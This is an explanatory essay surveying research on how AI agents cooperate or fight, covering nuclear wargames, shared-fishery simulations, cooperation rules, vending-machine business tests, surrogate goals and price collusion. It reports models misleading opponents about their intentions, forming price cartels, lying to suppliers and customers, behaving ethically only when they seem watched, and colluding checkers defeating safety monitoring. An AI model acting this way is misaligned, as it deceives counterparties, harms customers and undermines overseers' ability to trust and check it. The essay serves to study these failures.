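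Threats rarely made opponents comply. The models took 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from putting forces on alert to launching weapons, for which Payne could observe a response. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after only 18% of those that went as far as using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Payne reports that opponents typically escalated in return, though the other 75% of responses may include some in which the opponent stayed at the same level.

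At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme.

In more than 600 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

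The models also misled one another about their intentions. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons came into play, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see the record of earlier turns but failed to adjust. This is Fearon's problem of private information, made worse because a model that is honest about small matters can become more convincing when it lies about large ones.

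GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It was so restrained without one that it lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all eight. A side that expects to lose everything on the last turn has little reason to hold back, like the declining state in Fearon's theory that fights before its position gets worse. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may also have contributed.

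The rules of the game also discouraged compromise. Payne scored each contest by territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained ground, and a large enough lead won the game. Apart from avoiding mutual destruction, almost no deal would have left both sides better off. Refusing to concede therefore made sense under the scoring, which makes the refusals weaker evidence of what the models would do in a real negotiation, where both sides might trade one issue for another. The refusals are still worrying, because the models kept refusing when the alternative was a nuclear war that no real leader would count as a win.

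Payne's findings fit earlier work by Rivera and colleagues, who ran wargames among invented nations in 2024. Most of the models they tested escalated, suddenly and unpredictably. Some models started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

### A calmer result from a different test

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a much calmer result, even though GPT-5.2 was again one of the models. They wrote 76 descriptions of crises between states and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

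Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games of that length. But his three models used them in 64–86% of their games, so the number of turns doesn't explain the whole difference. The models in the benchmark also had no live opponent to retaliate, no territory to lose and no score to win.

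One weakness of the benchmark is that the models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% they sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A government that consulted such a model twice could get different recommendations.

Restraint in a crisis also didn't predict willingness to make agreements. Jensen and colleagues asked the same models whether a state should cooperate with limits on nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini declined in 69% of its answers. These refusals may reflect the available answers more than the models themselves. When the researchers repeated a few of the questions and let the models reject the listed options, the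 models did so in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. A yes-or-no choice rules out such conditional offers, which are often sensible in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Sharing a lake

Many real conflicts develop without threats, as each party takes slightly too much of something they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of an AI model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses.

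Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow back to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow back to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and empty the lake, which ends the fishing nine months early.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Most of the other models never did, and the weakest destroyed the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues think this was mainly because the models failed to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Even a completely selfish agent would benefit from keeping the resource alive, so many of these collapses had more to do with poor foresight than with a lack of goodwill.

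Those models are now very old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified version with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive, or 35 for the whole group, and the lake could supply 50. In 52.5% of the runs, every agent survived all 12 rounds, and in 72.5% at least one did. The first figure is similar to GPT-4o's score, but this test was harder because a single starving agent counted as a failure. Most of the eight were small, cheap models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

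When the agents could also propose laws and vote on them, groups survived without starvation in 75% of runs. That gain may be partly luck, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons he made. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that groups in a similar simulation survived more than twice as long when they elected leaders.

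Rehm then made fish scarce. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. Without laws, none of the 40 groups avoided starvation, and with laws only one did. On average, fewer than one agent in five survived. A total collapse is a pointless conflict even by a strict standard, since four agents could have lived without leaving the fifth worse off.

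The agents saw the solution but couldn't agree on who should go. They often proposed laws that would remove a member, but across all the versions they passed only 1.6% of those that would visibly and immediately remove a named agent. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to approve their own proposals when these turned out to remove themselves. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when these removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed the proposer. These agents put their own survival first even though they were copies of one model with the same values.

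Agents were far more willing to pass a law that would remove someone later. In a controlled test, voters approved the same removal 8% of the time when they could immediately see whom it would affect and 55% of the time when it would take effect only in a future crisis. People often find it easier to agree on a rule before they know who will be harmed by it. Rehm also gave some groups a shared reserve of 100 tons at the start. With it, all five agents survived in 10 of 40 runs, because they could pass laws to share out the reserve instead of removing anyone.

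### How close is this to a real dispute?

Most of these experiments use copies of one model, but real agents will often run on different models. Copies may make peace more easily because they tend to accept the same arguments about what is fair, but they may also escalate in the same way at the same time. Payne's games show both. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their war in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using any.

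Cooperation may be harder in groups whose members have different aims. Piatti and colleagues took a group of four GPT-4o agents and added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit, and the group's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Differences in power could also make cooperation harder. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to fish. A company that owned most of the boats on a real lake would have less reason to accept an equal share.

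Role-play makes some results hard to interpret. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios told the model that its opportunity might not come again. A model that acts recklessly in that role may only be following its prompt. The software experiment is better evidence in this respect because it used ordinary tools and an ordinary task. Anthropic also says something it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, though it does not report how often this happens.

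Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group. Their approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence in the prompt, such as one about duty to the community. A company could therefore make its agents much more or less stubborn with one line of instructions, possibly without intending to.

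None of the experiments had real principals with something to lose. In an office, somebody would probably notice that a program kept changing language, and could settle the matter with a phone call. Leaving agents alone for four hours may therefore exaggerate how long such fights would last. But without principals, the agents also had little to deter them from fighting, since they lost nothing themselves by wasting hours. Many real agents will be in the same position. They also lack some of the things that restrain people, since, as Anthropic points out, an agent has no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

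### Do more capable models fight less?

If greater intelligence made AIs cooperate, newer and larger models should do better in all these experiments. The results from Anthropic's software conflict and GovSim fit this prediction, but results from games with fixed rules are more mixed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 such games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the restaurant example.

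| Experiment | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Software conflict (Anthropic) | Opus 4.6: mostly force or no settlement | Mythos 5: truce in 98% of runs |
| Shared resources (Piatti and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B: 0% of runs survived | GPT-4o: 53% |
| Cooperation games, Anthropic models (Affonso) | Haiku 4.5: cooperated 39% of the time | Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| Cooperation games, Google models (Affonso) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% |
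| Cooperation games, small OpenAI models (Affonso) | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |

The fall among OpenAI's small models shows that newer models do not always cooperate more. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so size may have helped, but it did no better than the much older GPT-4o Mini. All 25 models were fairly similar in competitive games such as auctions. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason. He suggests that models have similar strategic skill because they are trained on much the same texts, while each company's later training shapes how willing they are to cooperate.

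Agents with high cooperation rates can also follow very different strategies. In the last round of a game whose length both sides know, neither can be punished afterward for defecting. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most earlier rounds but never in the last. Against a partner that always cooperated, an agent that defected only in the last round would get 32 points and leave its partner with 27. Two such agents would get 28 each, instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout.

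A large caveat to these figures is that the biggest models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, and just once in each combination. Some of those programs always defected, and Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its average depends partly on which opponents Affonso chose.

Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of all 25 models in the prisoner's dilemma, yet in Anthropic's software conflict experiment it was one of the two models that mostly fought to a lockout or never settled. The prisoner's dilemma came with a description of the other player, the payoffs and the two possible moves. In the software conflict, the model had to discover that the other agents existed, guess what they wanted and think of a compromise. A model that is willing to cooperate can therefore still start a fight because it doesn't recognize that the situation calls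 for cooperation.

Greater capability should help with that kind of failure, as it did in GovSim, where the weakest models could not foresee that the lake would run out of fish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that models trained to reason step by step better distinguish dilemmas that look alike but call for different choices. In Rehm's harshest version of the lake, extended reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All of those successful groups had removed at least one member, so better reasoning also made the agents more willing to sacrifice one another.

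Capability helps less when an agent understands the situation but prefers to hold out for more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without losing anything. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned about withholding help but performed badly because it was incompetent at the task. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its reasoning, although the task involved no market or money. Several models' failures to cooperate were deliberate.

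A longer memory can make an AI agent less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on the prisoner's dilemma without step-by-step reasoning. The model cooperated in 99% of its choices when shown one past round, but in 25% when shown 80. Three models from other companies cooperated almost every time however many rounds they were shown, so the effect depends on the model.

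More capable agents can also do more harm before they settle a dispute. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a settlement, and it warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action more quickly. When the dispute is over a program on a test computer, the winner can restore everyone's access an hour later. In a dispute over a hospital's records or a city's power supply, settling after an hour might be too late to prevent harm.

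## Can AI systems be made better at cooperating?

Most of the agents in these experiments had to cooperate without contracts or anyone to enforce promises. People could help them by changing the rules they interact under, their training, or their instructions. But a method that works in the laboratory is of little use if selfish companies won't adopt it, or if it fails against agents built by others.

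### Four changes to the rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first comparison of rules for getting language models to cooperate. They told each model to earn as many points as it could for itself. None of the rules forced the models to cooperate or added money from outside.

The restaurant bookings show how each rule works. If both sides cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

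Under *repetition*, the same players keep meeting and can see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the 50% at which cooperation can be worthwhile in this example.

Under *reputation*, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved, which can help a player tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved punishment.

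Under *mediation*, a player may hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. The mediator might promise to book one table for each user if both delegate, and every table for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator books every table for A, as A would have done anyway, so A never does worse by delegating. Mediation resembles the programs that cooperate only with a matching program, but it doesn't require anyone to read code.

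Under a *contract*, the players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose anyone who books every table must pay 3 to a user who booked only one. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 + 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases. Unlike the town's fine, the payment goes to the person who lost out.

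The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players can sustain cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the rules that depend on them. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the proof can't be used to predict which outcome real models will reach.

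### Four dilemmas and six models

One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma. Another was a *public goods game*, in which three players each decide whether to put one point into a pot. The pot grows by half, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes gets back only half of her own point, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if none of them do.

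In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each gets that amount. Otherwise the seller who named less gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, either could drop to $4 and collect $6. The rival could then drop to $3, and so on until both name $2.

In the *trust game*, an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add another $4. The business turns every dollar into four, and its owner either shares the proceeds equally or keeps them all. If the investor adds the money and the owner shares, each gets $10. But the owner could keep the whole $20, so a cautious investor holds on to the $4, and the owner keeps the $4 made from the first dollar.

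The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran every match-up three times for most rules and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

### Which rules helped?

Without any of these rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In the table, 0% is what the players would get if everyone defected, and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

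| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation failed partly because a good record did so little to encourage cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A few defectors can therefore spoil cooperation for everyone, since a player that punishes one of them may look like a defector to its next partner.

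The fuller version did no better, although it should have fixed this. Reputation also worked better when future rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. Both results suggest that the models had trouble using the records. This weakness is serious because agents on the open internet will often meet strangers they never deal with again.

Mediation was less effective mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate when delegating would have helped them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best move but then picked a move at random instead, to "stay unpredictable".

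Contracts were hardest to write for the trust game. Claude's proposals made cooperation a rational choice there 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models. The gains were also uneven. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, because it could also collect payments, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A company could therefore benefit from having contracts available and still lose money if its AI negotiates poorly.

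### Would selfish users accept these rules?

The last column of the table gives some reason to think AI systems can be made better at cooperating. With no special rule, users switched to models that earned more, which drove out the more cooperative ones, and everyone's earnings fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that survived cooperated well with one another. The reasons the models wrote for their decisions were mostly self-interested, so these methods don't depend on kindness that a company might later train away.

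Contracts and mediators need somebody to run them. In the experiment, software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan without fail. A court or a payment platform could do this for two firms, even if their agents came from different developers. Two rival governments have no outsider to do it. Repeated interaction doesn't require one, but it offers little protection if one side can end the game with a first strike.

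The models also had no special preparation for these games. A company might train an agent to find loopholes in contracts or to propose mediators that favour it. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the rules would hold up against such agents.

### Paying another agent to cooperate

Sometimes one agent can offer to pay the other. Suppose A can spend an hour on its own work, which is worth 1 to it, or help B, which is worth 10 to B and nothing to A. If B promises to pay 5 for the help, A gains 4 and B gains 5.

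This is easy because only A has to change what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides have to change, and the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that payments each side promises on its own don't produce cooperation. In later designs, payments therefore take effect in small steps or only after both sides accept them, as in *CoopEval*.

Researchers had earlier let small learning programs reward one another, and in 2023 and 2024 they tried contracts between language models. They have thus extended payments from simple programs to general-purpose models, though still mostly in small games with exact payoffs.

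A selfish principal will offer to pay for good behaviour whenever it expects to gain more than it pays, and the offer can work on any agent that values the money, no matter whose agent it is. But these payments can also encourage threats. If a principal becomes known for paying others not to overload its servers, an agent with no other interest in the servers may threaten to overload them to get paid.

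### Teaching another agent to cooperate

Many learning programs treat the other side's behaviour as fixed. If B's assistant currently books one table, A's assistant learns to book them all. But B's assistant is learning too, so it soon does the same, and both users end up with 1.

An agent that uses *opponent shaping* takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. Suppose A's assistant copies what B's did in the previous round. B's assistant then gets about 3 a round if it keeps cooperating and about 1 if it keeps defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and A gets about 3 as well.

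Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018. Their program calculated how a small change in its own strategy would alter the other program's next learning step, which required a good model of how the other program learned. Later versions did not need such a model and learned by trial and error how to influence the other program over a long series of games.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first study of opponent shaping with language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, makes one of two learning agents a "shaper" and gives it the information it needs as structured text. The study reports that the agents could influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This early result falls far short of showing that one company's agent could teach a rival's commercial product to cooperate.

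One obstacle is that the other agent has to be learning. Companies usually train a model and then release it with its weights fixed, so a single customer's agent can do little to change it. Agents that keep notes from one deal to the next may be easier to influence.

A shaper doesn't need the other side's consent, which makes it attractive to a selfish principal and risky for the other side. A's assistant could teach B's to accept the lopsided bargain described earlier, in which B always cooperates and A defects one time in five. B's principal would then want an agent that refuses to learn such lessons. If both principals send agents that try to teach and refuse to learn, the agents may never get past mutual defection.

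### What a simulated business shows about training

Developers can also try to give an agent better habits before it interacts with others. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, offers some evidence about this. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to a description quoted in Futurism. The models can also message and trade with one another. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the tests, reports that Mythos Preview's instructions included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly.

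According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of the other two behaviours.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on its pre-release tests of the model, gives a likely reason. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. This is unusually direct evidence that training can change how an agent treats others. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the change came from dropping the training, and its explanation covers Opus 4.7, not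 the cartels that Opus 4.6 had formed earlier.

Opus 4.8 behaved better but made less money. At the highest reasoning setting, it finished the year with an average of $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. At a lower setting the gap was smaller, $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length on the highest setting that it ran out of room and had to keep condensing its notes, so the missing training may not fully explain its poor result.

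A company that chose its agent by these profits alone would pick Opus 4.7. Any developer can train its models to be honest without a rival's permission, and everyone who deals with those models benefits, but the developer may lose customers. It would lose fewer if its honest models were also hard to cheat. For example, an agent that knows the usual price of a can of cola can reject a bad offer without falsely claiming to have a better one. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves models' business skills while keeping them ethical.

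Results from later models suggest this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planning to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In the Arena, where it played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competing offers too, and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi. Breaking a truce can help customers if the truce was a cartel, but an agent that often breaks its word will also find it hard to make legitimate deals.

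Good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real business either. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often identified the test as a simulation, and that when it refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. The older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment may stop when it sees no sign of being monitored.

### Making a fight harmless

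Contracts and better training may not help when two principals each expect the other to back down. In the earlier example of tough and modest agents, A's principal may expect to win 68 of the 100 at stake, while B's principal expects to win 48. Together they expect 116, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this, called a *safe Pareto improvement*. It changes the game so that nobody ends up worse off, no matter how the agents would have played the original, and somebody ends up better off in at least one case. The principals can therefore accept the change without agreeing on who would have won the original game.

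In the example, the principals start with the outcome both want to avoid. If both agents are tough, they fight, and A gets 50 on average while B gets 30. The principals agree that, instead of fighting, the agents will let a computer draw the winner, with a 60% chance for A. This avoids the losses from a fight, so A gets 60 on average and B gets 40.

They then instruct both agents to treat this draw as if it were exactly as bad as a real fight, worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. Nothing has changed from the agents' point of view, so they should make the same choices as before.

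| What the agents do | Principals' payoffs with a real fight (A, B) | Principals' payoffs with a draw (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both modest | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Only A tough | 68, 32 | 68, 32 |
| Only B tough | 52, 48 | 52, 48 |
| Both tough | 50, 30 | 60, 40 |

The instruction to dislike the draw is essential. If the agents valued the draw at its true worth, A's agent would get 60 against a tough B by being tough and only 52 by being modest. Each agent would always do better by being tough, so they would always end up with the draw. A principal who would have won 68 would get 60 instead, so the change would no longer be safe.

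### Will the agents play the same way?

The guarantee depends on the agents treating the new game just like the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that players will reach matching outcomes in two games if the games have the same structure and neither contains an option that a player would always do better to avoid.

This is plausible for an agent that considers only payoffs, but today's language models also react to wording. Rehm's agents did so when he changed one sentence in their prompt. A model might likewise be bolder when its prompt mentions a draw instead of a war, even with instructions to treat the two alike.

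Both principals also have to make the change, and each has a reason to cheat. If A secretly tells its agent what the draw is really worth, that agent will always be tough and get A either 68 or 60. The principals therefore need a way to check each other's instructions, or a platform they both trust to run the agents. A safe Pareto improvement protects them only if their agents' way of playing stays the same, but less harmful clashes may tempt them to choose tougher agents.

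Some versions don't change the agents' goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a *token game*, in which the two sides write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. The moves mean nothing by themselves, but both sides have committed to act in a particular way for each pair of moves.

Their example is a game of Chicken in which B has the extra option of conceding, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is more than the combined payoff of any other outcome, so A can give B a share for conceding and leave both better off. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for example, B concedes and A gives it 3 of the 8.

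| Written moves | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both sides have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Nobody does worse in any row. If both write "dare", they still crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The prospect of a crash has to remain bad because it discourages them from daring every time.

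Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. This shows that suitable agreements often exist, but not that AI agents or their principals would find and keep to them.

### Who would go first?

A principal may not need to wait for a joint agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs with a built-in offer to renegotiate. If two such programs are about to reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both. Against a program without the offer, a program with it can play as it otherwise would, so a principal has little to lose by installing the offer early.

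It also has little to gain until others do the same. Suppose agents clash in 10% of disputes and a principal loses 10 units in each clash. The offer saves an average of 1 unit per dispute if every opponent has it, but only 0.1 if a tenth do. If running it takes 0.2 units per dispute, it breaks even only when a fifth of opponents have it. A large developer could reach that share by building the offer into all its agents, since they would often meet one another. Agents from different developers would still need compatible versions.

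The operator of a marketplace could also adopt a safe improvement on everyone's behalf. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using safe improvements to compare sets of rules when nobody can predict which of several equilibria the players will reach. The operator could then choose rules that are better for everyone without guessing what would have happened under the old ones.

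### Redirecting threats

Surrogate goals, such as the harmless button in the earlier example, apply the same idea to threats. A company could also use a surrogate goal against ordinary extortion.

Suppose an extortionist threatens to destroy records worth 50 to a company unless the company pays 20. The company's agent pays 60% of the time, and the extortionist carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses. The company loses an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32.

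Now the company gives its agent a surrogate goal of protecting a worthless file as if it were worth 50. The extortionist threatens that file instead, and the agent still pays 60% of the time. When it refuses, the company loses nothing of value, so its average loss falls to 12. The extortionist still collects an average of 12 and has no reason to object, as long as the worthless file is no harder to destroy.

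The company can do this without the extortionist's agreement, but the extortionist has to understand the surrogate goal and believe it is real. A simple program that attacks thousands of companies in the same way would keep threatening the real records. A clever extortionist would also keep threatening them if they expected the agent to pay for the file only 30% of the time, because threatening the file would then bring in 6 on average instead of 12.

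A selfish company therefore has good reason to adopt a surrogate goal, but an equally good reason to undermine it later. Once the extortionist threatens the worthless file, the company would save money by telling its agent never to pay. An extortionist who foresaw this would ignore the file from the start, so the company has to give up its ability to change the agent's instructions.

Threats could also become more common, because someone who would hesitate to destroy hospital records might be willing to delete a worthless file. The average loss per threat falls from 32 to 12, so the company is better off as long as it receives fewer than about 2.7 times as many threats as before.

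## Could making AIs better at cooperating make things worse?

The methods that stop two agents from wasting money on a dispute could also help them cheat someone else. Suppose two petrol stations sign a contract under which whichever charges less must compensate the other. This would prevent a price war, just as a similar contract would stop the restaurant users from booking every table, but motorists would pay more for petrol.

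Dafoe and colleagues, who founded the field, name three ways that skill at cooperating could do harm. A group may use it to exclude or exploit outsiders. An agent may use it to coerce others. And agents may struggle to learn to cooperate without also learning to compete and punish.

### When people need rivals

Dafoe and colleagues' examples of harmful cooperation include bidders who rig an auction, students who share answers in an exam, and criminals who use reputation systems on hidden websites to trade with strangers. An exam measures what each student knows only if they work separately, and an auction reaches a fair price only if the bidders compete.

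AI safety often depends on the same kind of separation, because developers use one AI to check another's work. Suppose a checker catches 95% of attempted sabotage. Two independent checkers would miss one attempt in 400. If the second always agrees with the first, they miss one in 20, and if both collude with the saboteur, they miss every attempt. Hammond and colleagues warn that several of the more promising safety methods could fail if AIs learned to collude without people noticing. Better ways to make promises could also help misaligned AIs unite against people.

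### A promise and a threat use the same ability

Suppose A orders goods from B and promises to pay 100 on delivery. Once the goods arrive, A would be better off keeping the money, so B won't send them unless something will force A to pay.

Suppose A threatens to delete B's records, which are worth 50 to B, unless B hands over 20. Deleting them would leave A 5 worse off, so B can ignore the threat unless something will force A to carry it out.

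In both cases, A needs a way to commit to something it will later prefer not to do. A program that made A's promise believable could also make its threat believable. The promise leaves both sides better off, but the threat moves 20 from B to A, leaving B worse off than if A had been unable to commit.

Agents can also use other cooperative skills to either help or harm. An agent that knows what B most fears losing can offer a deal that protects it, or threaten to destroy it. Learning to sound trustworthy can help an agent reassure others or deceive them.

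Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring commitments that take effect only if everyone involved consents, as a contract does. B would sign a contract that guaranteed payment on delivery, but not one that let A delete its records. Requiring consent is a useful way to separate these two kinds of commitment, but it doesn't protect outsiders, since every member of a cartel would sign. It could also block some useful one-sided commitments, such as those of several American states that have each promised their presidential electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

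Removing every threat would also be unwise. The town's fine for booking every table is a threat too, and many agreements hold only because the parties expect to be punished if they break them.

Competition may be just as hard to remove from training. Dafoe and colleagues think that rivalry between groups has driven much of the growth of cooperation, in nature and in human history, and that making teams of agents compete might be a good way to teach teamwork. But a team can win by sharing information quickly or by misleading its opponents, and training that rewards only winning will strengthen both habits.

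### A cartel by the third round

Anthropic tested whether AI sellers would compete in a *Bertrand game*, a standard model of price competition in which the cheapest seller wins the customers. Each run had three to eight sellers. All paid a wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximize its own profit.

Suppose three sellers share 12 customers and all charge 16 for an item that costs them 10. Each sells four items and earns a profit of 24. If one seller dropped its price to 15, it would sell all 12 and earn 60. Its rivals would then undercut it, and the price would keep falling until it was close to 10 and nobody earned much.

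When the agents had a private channel, they colluded almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each was charging.

Anthropic connects this to how similar its agents are. When copies of a model all make the same choice, the differences that normally keep sellers competing can disappear.

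Collusion usually gets harder as the number of sellers grows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that economic theory and laboratory experiments support this, and that most research on colluding algorithms has covered only two firms using the same algorithm. A cartel of up to eight agents would therefore be striking if the agents came from different developers, but eight copies of one model may be more like a single seller with eight shops. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the game or how much profit the agents made, so the experiment shows that such agents can collude, but not how often they would or how much their collusion would cost customers.

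### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from much simpler software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) studied the German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms around 2017. There was no public list of these stations, so the researchers looked for ones that had suddenly changed how they set prices, such as by adjusting them more often or responding faster to rivals.

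Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary of the results that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had. Where only some had adopted it, margins did not rise.

Stations without a local competitor didn't increase their margins either. If the software had raised profits simply by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

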